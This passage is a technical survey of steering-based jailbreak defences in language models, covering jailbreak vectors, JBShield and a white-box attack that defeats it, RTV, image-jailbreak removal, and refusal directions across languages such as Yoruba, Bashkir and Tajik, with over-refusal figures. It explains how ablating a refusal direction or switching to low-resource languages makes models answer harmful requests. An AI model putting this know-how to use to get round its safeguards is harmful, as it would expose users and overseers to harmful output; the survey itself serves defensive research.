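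The new method also made the models mistakenly refuse considerably more harmless questions. On borderline harmless questions from OR-Bench, a benchmark of over-refusal, the refusal rate rose from 7% to 17% on Llama, from 2% to 21% on Mistral and from 5% to 23% on Qwen. AlphaSteer's rate was somewhat higher, at 24 to 26% on all three. However, the 500 borderline prompts used to train the new method also came from OR-Bench, which may have helped it. General ability changed little, and the largest loss on GSM8K was four points, on Qwen.

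On Qwen2.5-7B, Sheng and colleagues found that AlphaSteer raised refusals of harmless questions by less than two points on XSTest, while Chen and colleagues found a rise of 21 points on OR-Bench. Different training data may account for part of the gap, but a small increase on one benchmark of harmless questions does not guarantee a small increase on another.

Chen and colleagues also let attackers optimise GCG against their defence on Mistral. The score rose from 7% to 13%, and to 16% when the attack also searched for flat regions of the loss landscape. Undefended Mistral scored 63%.

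They measure subspace coverage to check whether the simulated jailbreaks resemble real ones. For each type of attack, they collect activations from real jailbreaks and find the ten directions along which these vary most. The coverage of a simulated activation is the share of its squared length that lies within those ten directions. For example, if the only direction were the horizontal axis, a simulated activation at (3, 4) would have a coverage of 9/25 = 0.36. The reported figure for each type of attack is the average coverage of the 20 simulated activations with the highest coverage. Sheng and colleagues use essentially the same ratio to check whether their training data cover harmless requests.

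As coverage rose during training for all six types of attack, the average StrongReject score fell. When Chen and colleagues removed the search for hard cases, coverage stayed low and the defence improved slowly, then levelled off at a worse score. When they instead simulated only activations that make the model begin its reply with a fixed phrase of agreement, coverage rose for just a few types of attack.

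They call the measure a proxy, not a causal proof. It averages only the best 20 simulated activations, so it can be high even when many others resemble no real attack. Computing it also requires real jailbreaks of the type being tested, so a defender cannot use it to check coverage of an attack that has not yet appeared.

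## Can removing a direction undo a jailbreak?

All the defences above push activations towards refusal. Another strategy is to remove the jailbreak's effect on the activations. If a model refuses a plain request but answers a disguised version, the two must produce different activations, and a defender can measure the difference. Subtracting it while the model processes the disguised request should move the activations back to roughly where the plain request would have put them. The model's existing safety training should then make it refuse.

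### Jailbreak vectors

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, tested this idea on four open chat models that are fairly easy to jailbreak: Vicuna 7B, Vicuna 13B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B. They combined 352 harmful prompts with 25 types of jailbreak, such as personas, restrictions on the style of the reply, and GCG's optimised suffixes. They left out Base64 and ROT13 jailbreaks, so the results do not cover encoded requests.

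For each type j, they ran the same requests with and without the jailbreak. They recorded the activations at the last token of the instruction, in a middle layer, and averaged the differences to get a jailbreak vector:

v_j = mean of (activation with jailbreak j − activation without it)

Both versions contain the same request, so its subject matter largely cancels out. To defend the model, they scaled all the vectors to the same length and subtracted one of them at every token position:

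x′ = x − v_j

Reversing the sign of v_j gives the average activation on refused harmful requests minus the average on disguised ones, many of which the model answers. AdaSteer derives its refusal direction from a similar comparison. Subtracting a jailbreak vector is therefore much like adding a fixed refusal vector, with the same risk for harmless requests.

To test whether a vector from one type of jailbreak works on others, Ball and colleagues collected 20 prompts of each type that they had not used to build that type's vector. They chose only successful prompts, so the attack success rate before steering was 100%. The table gives the rate after steering with some of the vectors, averaged over all jailbreak types. The figures are from the conference version, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), which revised them slightly.

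| Source of the subtracted vector | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen1.5 14B | MPT 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted reply style | 0.4% | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| GCG suffixes | 0% | 0% | 0% | not built |
| "Evil confidant" persona | 0% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 10.7% |
| Distractors | 1.9% | 13.9% | 0% | 2.1% |
| Wikipedia article with a title | 13.1% | 10.0% | 0.4% | 5.7% |
| Random vector | 66.2% | 56.5% | 61.3% | 71.4% |

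GCG suffixes are unreadable and differ from prompt to prompt, yet the GCG vector stopped every jailbreak in the test on all three models, including those that used personas or asked for poems.

The random vector has the same length as the others and shows how much of the effect comes from disturbing the model. It stopped between 29% and 43% of the jailbreaks, sometimes by damaging the reply. On Qwen, it cut the success rate of one persona jailbreak to 30%, but the model produced only truncated fragments. The jailbreak vectors mostly produced direct refusals.

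Transfer was weakest for the Wikipedia vector on the two Vicuna models, the distractors vector on Vicuna 7B and the evil confidant vector on MPT. No vector did badly on all the models. Cosine similarities between jailbreak vectors were mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, but the Wikipedia vectors were somewhat less similar to the rest, which may explain their weaker transfer. On Qwen, vectors from the middle layers worked much better than those from early or late layers.

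The 2026 version adds three Llama models with stronger safety training. Few of the jailbreaks worked on them, so the tests used only 37 to 50 prompts per model. The vectors reduced the attack success rate to 0–5% on Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B, and to 9–18% on Llama 3.2 3B. With a random vector, the rate stayed at 57–85%.

Steering also reduced accuracy on MMLU, by up to 2.8 points on the Vicuna and MPT models, up to 5 on the Llama models and 16 on Qwen. Qwen was also the model where the defence stopped nearly every jailbreak, so the vectors may have been too strong for it. Ball and colleagues suggest tuning the strength and the layer, and leave other benchmarks to future work. MMLU does not measure how often the steered models refuse harmless requests.

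### How much of the effect comes from harmfulness?

Subtracting a jailbreak vector might undo a jailbreak by restoring the model's recognition of harm. To test this, Ball and colleagues asked ChatGPT to rewrite each harmful question as a harmless one with mostly the same words, and used the pairs to estimate a harmfulness direction. On every model except MPT, the jailbreak vectors pointed partly away from this direction. Successful jailbreaks also lowered the activations' similarity to it, but the size of the drop did not predict how often a type of jailbreak succeeded.

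They then removed the harmfulness component from each jailbreak vector and repeated the steering. Suppose a jailbreak vector is (−3, 4) and the harmfulness direction is (1, 0). Subtracting the full vector raises harmfulness by 3. Without its harmfulness component the vector is (0, 4), and subtracting it leaves harmfulness unchanged.

These reduced vectors worked much less well on three of the four models. The average attack success rate after steering rose from 2% to 48% on Vicuna 13B, from 2% to 40% on Vicuna 7B and from 0% to 30% on Qwen, but only from 5% to 7% on MPT. Harmfulness therefore accounts for much of the effect on the first three models, but for almost none of it on MPT.

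Removing the harmfulness component barely changed how similar the jailbreak vectors were, so most of what they share lies outside the harmfulness direction. On three models, that shared part did much less to stop jailbreaks. High cosine similarity between two vectors is therefore weak evidence that they affect the model in the same way.

Some of what Ball and colleagues describe as suppressed recognition of harm may instead be suppressed refusal. They identify the last instruction token as the tag that closes the user's turn. That tag belongs to the chat template, and Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that activations at the end of the template track refusal more closely than harm. Ball and colleagues knew that these tags were linked to refusal, so they repeated the measurement with a direction averaged over all tokens. The drop in harmfulness remained but was smaller on every model except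 MPT.

### Why ablation can make things worse

Subtracting a vector and ablating its direction can have opposite effects. A course project posted on an online forum tried both on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. The project computed a jailbreak direction by taking the model's average activation when a jailbreak led it to answer forbidden questions and subtracting the average when it refused the same questions asked directly. Subtracting this vector at one layer reduced the attack success rate from 60% to 0%, and also worked on 18 groups of jailbreak prompts with no examples in the training data. Ablating the same direction at every layer made the model much more vulnerable to jailbreaks. Both interventions made the model refuse some harmless prompts.

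The project tested only one forbidden question, about hacking an email account, so the 0% does not show that the defence works on other harmful requests. The author could not explain why ablation failed, but the arithmetic suggests a reason. Suppose refused requests average −4 along the jailbreak direction, successful jailbreaks 2 and harmless requests 1. The jailbreak vector then has length 6.

| Type of request | Before | After subtraction | After ablation |
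|---|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful request | −4 | −10 | 0 |
| Successful jailbreak | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| Harmless request | 1 | −5 | 0 |

Subtraction moves the jailbreak to where the model refuses, but it moves the harmless request there too. Ablation moves everything to zero, which in this example is closer to the jailbreaks than to the refused requests, so it barely changes the jailbreak and removes what made the model refuse the plain request.

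Ablation also gives the same result if the sign of the direction is reversed, because the direction appears twice in the formula. "Answered minus refused" is a common estimate of the refusal direction with its sign reversed, so ablating it should have much the same effect as ablating the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues showed makes models answer harmful requests. This explanation fits the result, but the project did not test it. A defender who wants the model to refuse more should not ablate a direction the model uses to refuse.

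### JBShield's two concepts

*JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) separately estimates a "toxic concept" for harm and a "jailbreak concept" for the effect of the jailbreak, then changes both. The toxic concept is the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, and the jailbreak concept is the difference between jailbreak prompts and plain harmful ones.

To extract a concept, they pair prompts from the two sets at random and subtract one prompt's last-token activations from the other's. They stack the differences as rows of a matrix and use singular value decomposition to find the single direction that best accounts for them. If the rows mostly point the same way, this direction is close to the difference in means. The vocabulary items that best match a direction give some idea of its content. Words such as "toxic" and "danger" match the toxic concept, and "sure" and "yes" match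 the jailbreak concept.

JBShield gives each new prompt two scores. Let h be the prompt's activation at the last token, v_t the toxic direction and v_j the jailbreak direction:

toxic score = cos(h − mean harmless activation, v_t)

jailbreak score = cos(h − mean harmful activation, v_j)

Each score uses its own layer, and JBShield flags the prompt as a jailbreak if both scores exceed their thresholds. A plain harmful request should score high only on the toxic concept, and the model can refuse it unaided. For a flagged prompt, JBShield strengthens the toxic concept and weakens the jailbreak concept:

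h′ = h + δ_t v_t at the toxic layer

h′ = h − δ_j v_j at the jailbreak layer

The numbers δ_t and δ_j set the strengths. Unlike Ball and colleagues' method, JBShield is designed to leave harmless requests alone by acting only on flagged prompts.

JBShield cut the average attack success rate from 61% to 2% across five open models and nine attacks, including Base64 encoding and translation into Zulu. Its detector reached an average F1 score of 0.94.

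Zhang and colleagues conclude that models recognise the harm in jailbreak prompts, while Ball and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks reduce that recognition. Both can be true, because a harm signal can weaken but stay above a detection threshold.

The 2% depends on the generous assumption that the defender already knows which type of attack a prompt uses. Derya and Sunar (2026) point out in *Revisiting JBShield* that the detector relies on this, because JBShield needs 30 example jailbreaks for calibration and computes a separate jailbreak direction and layer for each type of attack. They also designed an attack that uses full knowledge of JBShield. On Llama-3-8B, it obtained harmful answers in 41 to 53% of cases against the detector and 24 to 31% against the mitigation.

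### The rebuilt defence

Derya and Sunar attribute the failure to JBShield's design, which checks each concept at only one layer and lets a prompt pass if either score is low. Their replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), detects jailbreaks but doesn't steer the model. For each prompt, it computes the cosine similarity between the activations and the refusal direction at the last five tokens in each of three layers, which gives 15 numbers.

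RTV learns the usual pattern of these numbers from 100 harmless and 100 plain harmful prompts, with no jailbreaks. It then scores each new prompt by its distance from the nearer group. It sets the threshold so that 95% of the calibration prompts score below it. A plain harmful request counts as normal, because the model should refuse it anyway.

The measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much each number usually varies and how the numbers vary together. For a single number with a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.02, a value of 0.14 is three units from the mean. With a standard deviation of 0.06, it would be only one unit away.

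At this threshold, RTV detected all 164 prompts from the attack on JBShield, but it also flagged 7 of 100 harmless test prompts. With a stricter threshold meant to allow 1% false alarms, it detected 133 of the 164.

The nine standard attacks had 50 prompts each. JBShield learned from 30 examples of each type, while RTV used none. RTV detected every prompt from five attacks and 96% of a collection of human-written jailbreaks. It detected fewer prompts than JBShield on the other three: 88% against 98% on GCG, 72% against 97% on AutoDAN and 58% against 77% on PAIR. Derya and Sunar report that PAIR's prompts, which read like ordinary text, produce activations close to those of harmless prompts.

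They also tested RTV against attacks optimised with full knowledge of the defence. The best attack succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as many optimisation steps as the attack on JBShield. They attribute this to the difficulty of suppressing refusal and imitating a harmless prompt at the same time. This explanation is hard to assess because the paper defines the refusal direction as harmful minus harmless, which should give harmful prompts the higher values, but reports negative values for harmful prompts and positive values for harmless ones. The measured 7% success rate does not depend on the explanation, but it comes from one model and one family of attacks.

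### Do jailbreaks share one direction?

Because their vectors transferred so well, Ball and colleagues suggest that different jailbreaks work through a shared mechanism. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) argue instead that different types of jailbreak exploit different features. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful prompts and recorded which attempts succeeded on five open models. They then trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict success from the activation at the last prompt token.

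When the training data included all the attack types, the probes were more than 80% accurate on three models and at least 70% accurate on Gemma 7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Kirch and colleagues then left each of the ten most successful attacks out of training in turn. Average accuracy on the omitted attack was 74 to 79% for Ministral 8B, depending on the type of probe, but only 41 to 64% for the other four models. For many attacks, the probes did worse than random guessing.

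This result conflicts with Ball and colleagues' less than it first appears to, because a probe can fail on a new attack even when the same direction separates that attack's successes from its failures. Suppose one attack's successes lie at 3 along some direction and its failures at 1, so the probe learns a cut-off of 2. If another attack's successes lie at 7 and its failures at 5, the same direction still separates them, but the probe predicts that every attempt will succeed because both values are above 2. Kirch and colleagues also acknowledge that there may be universal features their probes could not detect.

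Ball and colleagues' experiments show that different jailbreaks respond to the same remedy, but this is not strong evidence that they work in the same way. Subtracting any of their vectors pushes activations from the average disguised request towards the average refused one. A large enough push of that kind might restore refusal regardless of how the jailbreak had suppressed it.

This means that steering a model towards refusal may generalise to new jailbreaks better than a test that decides when to steer. CAST's results fit this, since its gate missed many jailbreaks that fixed addition blocked. The evidence from Kirch and colleagues' probes is indirect, however, because the probes separate successful jailbreaks from failed ones, whereas a gate has to separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

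Kirch and colleagues also used their probes to steer the models, at strengths chosen to keep MMLU accuracy roughly constant. On 100 plain harmful requests, the models complied 21% of the time on average without steering. Steering along the linear probe's single direction reduced this to 15%, steering with a small neural network reduced it to 5%, and fine-tuning on the same data reduced it to 12%. The neural network may have done better than the single direction because the change it makes depends on the activation, as in Chen and colleagues' defence. These requests contained no jailbreaks, so the comparison does not show which method would generalise better to new jailbreaks.

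### Removing only what an image adds

Vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, make it easier to isolate a jailbreak's effect. Adding even a blank image to a harmful request can make such a model answer it. A defender can run the same text without the image and compare the activations to see exactly what the image changed.

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, built a defence called JRS-Rem on this comparison. They took 50 harmful inputs that the model answered and 50 that it refused, all from a dataset called HADES. The average activation on the answered inputs minus the average on the refused ones, scaled to length one, gives the jailbreak direction d. For a new input, they compute how far the image has moved the activation along d:

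s = (activation with image − activation without image) · d

If s is more than 0.2 of the total shift's length, the defence subtracts that part of the shift:

h′ = h − s d

This differs from both subtracting a fixed vector and fully ablating the direction. Suppose, in the earlier example, that the text alone puts a request at −4 and the image moves it to 2. Then s is 6, and removing it returns the request to −4, where the model refuses. If the image moves a harmless request from 1 to 1.2, and most of its effect lies in other directions, the gate stays shut and nothing changes.

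The direction from HADES also worked on other datasets. The table gives the range of attack success rates for LLaVA-1.5-7B across three kinds of image.

| Dataset | No defence | JRS-Rem |
|---|---|---|
| HADES | 74–85% | 9–12% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 80–81% | 8–13% |
| RedTeam2K | 38–50% | 18–22% |

Wei and colleagues also computed nine directions, one for each combination of dataset and image type. At the layer they compared, every pair had a cosine similarity above 0.7. Transfer was less complete when the harmful content appeared only in the image. The attack success rate on these HADES inputs fell from 67% to 35% on LLaVA, but from 68% to 4% on InternVL-Chat-19B.

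The choice of which inputs to contrast seems to matter. ShiftDC, a competing method, removes the shift along a direction from harmless to harmful inputs. On LLaVA, it left the attack success rate on HADES between 65% and 73%. Wei and colleagues argue that these models usually recognise the harm but fail to refuse, noting that many of the harmful answers contained safety warnings. If so, the useful contrast is between harmful inputs that the model answers and harmful inputs that it refuses, because harm is present in both. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the contrast.

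JRS-Rem had almost no effect on LLaVA's ordinary abilities. Scores on two benchmarks of image questions did not change, and the score on a third, MM-Vet, fell from 32.1 to 31.6. These benchmarks do not test harmless requests that sound dangerous, so they give little information about over-refusal.

The result is good evidence that one direction can work across datasets, but all the jailbreaks involved an image, so it doesn't show whether the varied text jailbreaks in Kirch and colleagues' data share a direction. The method also needs a version of the input without the jailbreak, which is easy to get by deleting an image but harder when the disguise is written into the text. A request written entirely in cipher leaves no plain text to compare it with. Wei and colleagues accordingly state that JRS-Rem does not defend against text-only jailbreaks.

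## Does a refusal direction work across languages?

Nearly all the directions described so far come from English prompts. They can help against harmful requests in Yoruba or Tajik only if the model uses roughly the same direction to refuse in those languages. Researchers have tested this in three ways, and the results do not always agree. One is to estimate a direction separately in two languages and check whether the two are nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity close to 1. Another is to ablate one language's direction and check whether the model starts to answer harmful requests in another language. The third, and the only one that resembles a defence, is to add one language's direction and check whether the model starts to refuse harmful requests in another.

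### PolyRefuse

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, ran all three tests. They used Google Translate to translate Arditi and colleagues' English prompts into 13 other languages. The resulting dataset, PolyRefuse, has the same 572 harmful test prompts in every language. To score a reply, they translated it into English and passed it to WildGuard, a classifier that detects refusals. The table gives the compliance rate before any intervention.

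| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| German | 3.5% | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 14.9% | 3.1% |
| Thai | 10.0% | 21.0% | 4.5% |
| Japanese | 25.0% | 22.2% | 5.4% |
| Korean | 29.2% | 23.4% | 7.9% |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 74.0% | 56.6% |
| Seven others | 2.3–9.1% | 8.7–16.3% | 1.0–3.8% |

Wang and colleagues call a language safety-aligned if the model reliably refuses harmful requests in it, and they flag compliance rates above 10%. German, Chinese and Thai all exceed 10% on Qwen, but they still use them as examples of safety-aligned languages, so 10% is not a strict limit. In practice, the label seems to cover every language in the dataset except Yoruba.

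A model's compliance rate in Yoruba may overstate how often it gives harmful answers. When Wang and colleagues translated the Yoruba prompts back into English, their similarity to the originals was 72 out of 100, compared with 82 to 91 for ten other languages, so some prompts may have lost part of their meaning. The model may also barely understand the request. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B never refused a Yoruba prompt, but that refusal was more weakly correlated with attack success in Yoruba (−0.41) than in English (−0.84).

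### Ablation in other languages

Wang and colleagues estimated a refusal direction from English prompts and ablated it while the model processed the translated ones. This substantially raised compliance across the languages in models from the Yi, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. They then repeated the test on the three models in the table, using German, Chinese and Thai directions. Each direction raised compliance to around 90% or more in the other safety-aligned languages. Japanese, Korean and Russian directions also transferred well.

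General damage to the model does not explain the result. On Llama, ablating the English direction cut the refusal rate in English from 99% to 2% and lowered the MMLU score by half a point. Ablating two other candidate directions left the refusal rate at 55% and 100%, and each lowered the MMLU score by more than two points.

Refusal directions transferred to Yoruba much better than from it. On Gemma, ablating the English direction raised compliance with Yoruba requests from 57% to 87%, so most of the model's Yoruba refusals depended on that direction. A direction estimated from Yoruba prompts had little effect in most other languages, though it worked somewhat better on Gemma, the model that refuses the most Yoruba requests.

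Wang and colleagues tested only one such language, Yoruba, so they could not tell whether the problem was specific to it. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) therefore adds Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language spoken in Russia) and Tajik (a close relative of Persian). On a scale of language resources from 0 to 5, Belarusian is in class 3, like Thai, Yoruba is in class 2, and Bashkir and Tajik are in class 1. Ivanova checked the machine translations through Russian, Turkish and Persian, and has the least confidence in the Bashkir ones.

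She followed Wang and colleagues' procedure on a single model, Qwen2.5-14B. Before any intervention, the model complied with 5% of harmful requests in English, 25% in Belarusian, 62% in Yoruba, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik.

### The ceiling effect

Ablation can't raise compliance much in a language where the model already answers almost everything. Ablating the English refusal direction raised compliance by about 75 percentage points in Belarusian but only 10 in Bashkir, where the largest possible increase was 12.

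To correct for this ceiling effect, Ivanova divides the rise in compliance by the largest rise possible:

Δ = (after − before) / (1 − before)

A Δ of 1 means that ablation removed every refusal, and 0 means that it changed nothing. In Belarusian, compliance rose from 0.24 to 0.99, so Δ = 0.75 / 0.76 = 0.99, or 1.00 with less rounding. In Bashkir, it rose from 0.879 to 0.977, so Δ = 0.098 / 0.121 = 0.81. Ablating the English direction therefore removed about four fifths of the refusals in Bashkir.

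Ivanova ablated each of four directions in each of four languages. The table gives the compliance rate afterwards, with Δ in brackets.

| Source of the direction | English requests | Belarusian requests | Bashkir requests | Tajik requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% (1.00) | 99.8% (1.00) | 97.7% (0.81) | 99.1% (0.89) |
| Belarusian | 93.2% (0.93) | 95.5% (0.94) | 89.5% (0.13) | 96.5% (0.56) |
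| Bashkir | 5.9% (0.01) | 43.9% (0.25) | 72.2% (−1.30) | 84.6% (−0.91) |
| Tajik | 33.2% (0.30) | 71.9% (0.63) | 88.6% (0.06) | 92.0% (0.00) |

The Belarusian direction transferred almost as well as the English one, except to Bashkir, where the 95% confidence interval for compliance after ablation (86.9% to 92.1%) includes the starting rate. Ivanova calls Belarusian partially aligned, but its starting compliance of 25% is no higher than that of Japanese or Korean on Llama. Wang and colleagues count those two languages as safety-aligned, so the two papers agree more than their labels suggest.

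Ablating the Tajik direction raised compliance from 25% to 72% in Belarusian and from 5% to 33% in English, and the confidence intervals are far from the starting rates. Ivanova's conclusion that the Bashkir and Tajik directions do not reliably change refusal in any language is therefore too strong for Tajik. The ablation had no measurable effect in Tajik or Bashkir, but in those languages there were few refusals to remove.

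The normalised measure, Δ, also becomes unstable when the starting compliance rate is high. In Tajik, the model refused about 46 of the 572 prompts, so each changed reply moves Δ by about 0.02. Negative values are not comparable between languages because the lower limit of Δ varies. If compliance fell to zero, Δ would be −0.05 in English and −7.3 in Bashkir. Ablating the supposed Bashkir refusal direction made the model refuse more Bashkir requests, with compliance falling from 88% to 72%, which gives a Δ of −1.30.

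### Why a language with few refusals gives a poor direction

The English direction removed most of the remaining Bashkir refusals, while the direction estimated from Bashkir prompts produced no net reduction. This suggests that the model uses something close to the English direction when it refuses in Bashkir, and that the Bashkir direction failed because it was poorly estimated.

The difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts can be a poor estimate of the refusal direction when the model refuses few of the harmful prompts. Suppose that along the true refusal direction, refused harmful prompts average 6, answered harmful prompts average 1 and harmless prompts average 0. Suppose too that harmful and harmless prompts differ by 2 along a perpendicular direction, for reasons such as writing style. If the model refuses 90% of the harmful prompts, their average along the refusal direction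 is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5. The difference in means is then (5.5, 2), which has a cosine similarity of 0.94 with the true direction. If the model refuses only 10%, the difference is (1.5, 2) and the cosine similarity drops to 0.6.

Wang and colleagues guard against this by discarding harmful prompts that the model seems likely to answer. For each language, they identify the tokens that typically open a refusal, such as "I" in English or "Ich" in German. If p is the total probability of these tokens at the start of the reply, the refusal score is

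log p − log(1 − p)

which is negative when p is below one half. They drop every harmful prompt with a negative score and sample 128 of the rest. This keeps most answered prompts out of the average, but a language with few refusals may not have 128 prompts left.

Neither paper reports how many remained. PolyRefuse has 260 harmful training prompts per language, according to *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026). The rough estimates below assume that each model refused the same share of these prompts as it did of the test prompts.

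| Language and model | Refusal rate on test prompts | Estimated refused training prompts |
|---|---|---|
| English, Qwen2.5-14B | 95.1% | 247 |
| Belarusian, Qwen2.5-14B | 75.3% | 196 |
| Yoruba, Gemma-2-9B | 43.4% | 113 |
| Yoruba, Qwen2.5-14B | 38.5% | 100 |
| Yoruba, Qwen2.5-7B | 26.0% | 68 |
| Yoruba, Llama-3.1-8B | 17.1% | 44 |
| Bashkir, Qwen2.5-14B | 12.1% | 31 |
| Tajik, Qwen2.5-14B | 8.0% | 21 |

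Of these, only English and Belarusian reach 128. The true numbers could differ because the filter checks only the opening token, while WildGuard judges the whole reply. But the estimate for Tajik is so low that the shortage is probably real. An average over 21 prompts has about two and a half times the random error of an average over 128. The choice of layer and token position is even less reliable because it uses 32 validation prompts per language. At the refusal rates above, the model would refuse about three of 32 harmful prompts in Tajik and four in Bashkir.

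Sample size cannot be the whole explanation, because Tajik probably had fewer refused prompts than Bashkir and still gave the better direction. The reason for the refusals may also matter. Aziz and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B refused 43.5% of harmful Yoruba requests and 39.8% of harmless ones, a gap of less than four points. They used GPT-4o-mini as judge, which counts more refusals in Yoruba than WildGuard does. Most of those refusals can have little to do with harm, and some may come from failing to understand the request. Wang and colleagues filter only the harmful prompts, so the harmless average in such a language also includes many refused prompts, and subtracting it cancels part of the refusal signal.

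Gemma's better Yoruba direction is consistent with both explanations. Gemma refuses more harmful Yoruba requests than Llama or Qwen2.5-7B, and Aziz and colleagues measured its selectivity in Yoruba at 36 points. Estimating an English direction from only 20 or 30 prompts could isolate the effect of sample size, but neither Wang and colleagues nor Ivanova reports doing this.

### Are the directions parallel?

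Wang and colleagues say that refusal directions are similar in all the language pairs they examined, including those with Yoruba. They compared each language's refusal direction with the difference-in-means vectors of other languages, at every layer and at each template token after the instruction. Similarity was consistently high around the layer from which the direction was taken, which was about layer 12 in Llama, 15 to 19 in Qwen2.5-7B and 19 to 23 in Gemma. Their two-dimensional plots also show arrows for different languages running side by side, but they describe the arrows as illustrative in a footnote, so the plots add little evidence beyond the measured similarities.

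On Qwen2.5-14B, Ivanova found that only the Belarusian refusal direction was close to the English one. The Yoruba, Bashkir and Tajik directions differed substantially from it. At layer 30, the layer the English direction came from, the Bashkir and English directions had a cosine similarity of about −0.01.

The two papers compared directions in different models. Wang and colleagues included Qwen2.5-14B when they ablated the English direction, but they compared directions only in the three smaller models. When Ivanova looked across all layers, Bashkir's similarity to English peaked around layers 35 to 40 and Tajik's around layers 20 to 25, so a comparison only at layer 30 can miss a match at another layer.

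Noise in the estimates also lowers the cosine. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random error is almost always nearly perpendicular to the true direction. If the error is as long as the true vector, the cosine between the estimate and the true vector is about 0.71. If it is three times as long, the cosine is about 0.32. Noise could explain part of the result for Bashkir and Tajik. It doesn't explain the disagreement over Yoruba well, because Qwen2.5-14B probably had more refused Yoruba prompts to learn from than Llama or Qwen2.5-7B. Wang and colleagues present their similarities as heatmaps, so it is hard to say how large the disagreement is.

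*Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (Faruna, 2026) reports a "drift" of 0.95 between English and Yoruba on Llama-3-8B. This is weak evidence against parallel refusal directions because the figure compares average activations on harmful prompts without subtracting those on harmless prompts, so it includes everything that distinguishes the two languages.

Ablating the English refusal direction removed most Bashkir refusals, even though the direction estimated for Bashkir was perpendicular to it. Transfer therefore does not require the two estimated directions to be parallel, and a low cosine similarity may reflect a poor estimate more than a difference in how the model refuses.

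### How well do the models separate harmful from harmless requests?

If the directions are parallel, the high compliance in Yoruba needs another explanation. Wang and colleagues argue that harmful and harmless prompts lie closer together in languages other than English, which weakens the refusal signal. They measure the separation with the Silhouette score. For each activation, let a be its average distance to the other activations in its own group and b its average distance to those in the other group. Its score is

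(b − a) / max(a, b)

and the overall score is the average over all activations. If a is 4 and b is 5, the score is 0.2, and if b is 8, it is 0.5. Compact groups that lie far apart score close to 1, while overlapping groups score close to 0. A negative score means that an activation is closer to the wrong group.

| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-14B (Ivanova) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
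| English | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| German | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.29 | – |
| Chinese | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.28 | – |
| Thai | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.28 | – |
| Belarusian | – | – | – | 0.17 |
| Yoruba | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Tajik | – | – | – | 0.07 |
| Bashkir | – | – | – | 0.05 |

English has the highest score on every model, as the explanation predicts. Across the other languages, the score predicts compliance poorly on Llama and Qwen2.5-7B. Llama answers 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German, even though Yoruba has the higher score. Wang and colleagues attribute this to harmful Yoruba prompts being tightly grouped but still poorly separated from harmless ones. They may be right, but that would make the score a weak test of their original explanation.

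The scores fit better on Ivanova's model, where the two languages with the most refusals have the highest scores and the three with the fewest have the lowest. However, the Yoruba score falls from 0.29 on the 7B Qwen model to 0.09 on the 14B model, although the larger model refuses more of the harmful Yoruba requests. Aziz and colleagues dispute the explanation itself and argue that the models often separate harmful from harmless requests in low-resource languages but fail to act on the difference.

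### Does adding the direction protect?

Wang and colleagues added English, German and Thai refusal directions at a single layer, and each reduced compliance to nearly zero in most languages. Yoruba was again the exception. On Gemma, the English direction reduced compliance in Yoruba only from 58% to 28%. Ivanova added the English direction in her three languages and found a similar split.

| Language and model | Before | After | Fall in points | Share of compliance removed |
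|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian, Qwen2.5-14B | 24% | 1% | 23 | 96% |
| Yoruba, Gemma-2-9B | 58% | 28% | 30 | 52% |
| Bashkir, Qwen2.5-14B | 88% | 41% | 47 | 53% |
| Tajik, Qwen2.5-14B | 92% | 43% | 49 | 53% |

Ivanova describes the effect on Tajik as the weakest of her three languages. Tajik did have the highest remaining compliance, but it also had the largest fall in percentage points. The English direction stopped about half of the harmful answers in each of Yoruba, Bashkir and Tajik. However, a defence that still lets through two in five harmful requests offers little protection against someone who can reword a request and try again.

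Ablating the English direction worked better in Bashkir and Tajik than adding it did, removing 81% and 89% of the remaining refusals. The two tests involve different requests. Ablation has to make the model answer the few requests it already refuses, which presumably lie well along the refusal direction, while addition has to make it refuse the many it answers, which may start much further from refusal. Adding the direction at a higher strength might make the model refuse more of them. Wang and colleagues kept the strength between 0 and 1, and neither paper reports how compliance changes as the strength increases.

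Wang and colleagues also tried subtracting a jailbreak vector, the average activation on harmful requests that the model answered minus the average on those it refused. They tested this on harmful requests that the model had answered in six safety-aligned languages. Compliance fell from 100% to between 0% and 25%, reaching zero in three of the languages on Llama, five on Gemma and none on Qwen. Some of these figures probably rest on very few prompts, since Gemma answered only 1.4% of the harmful German requests, or about eight. The test also didn't include Yoruba, where a defence would matter most.

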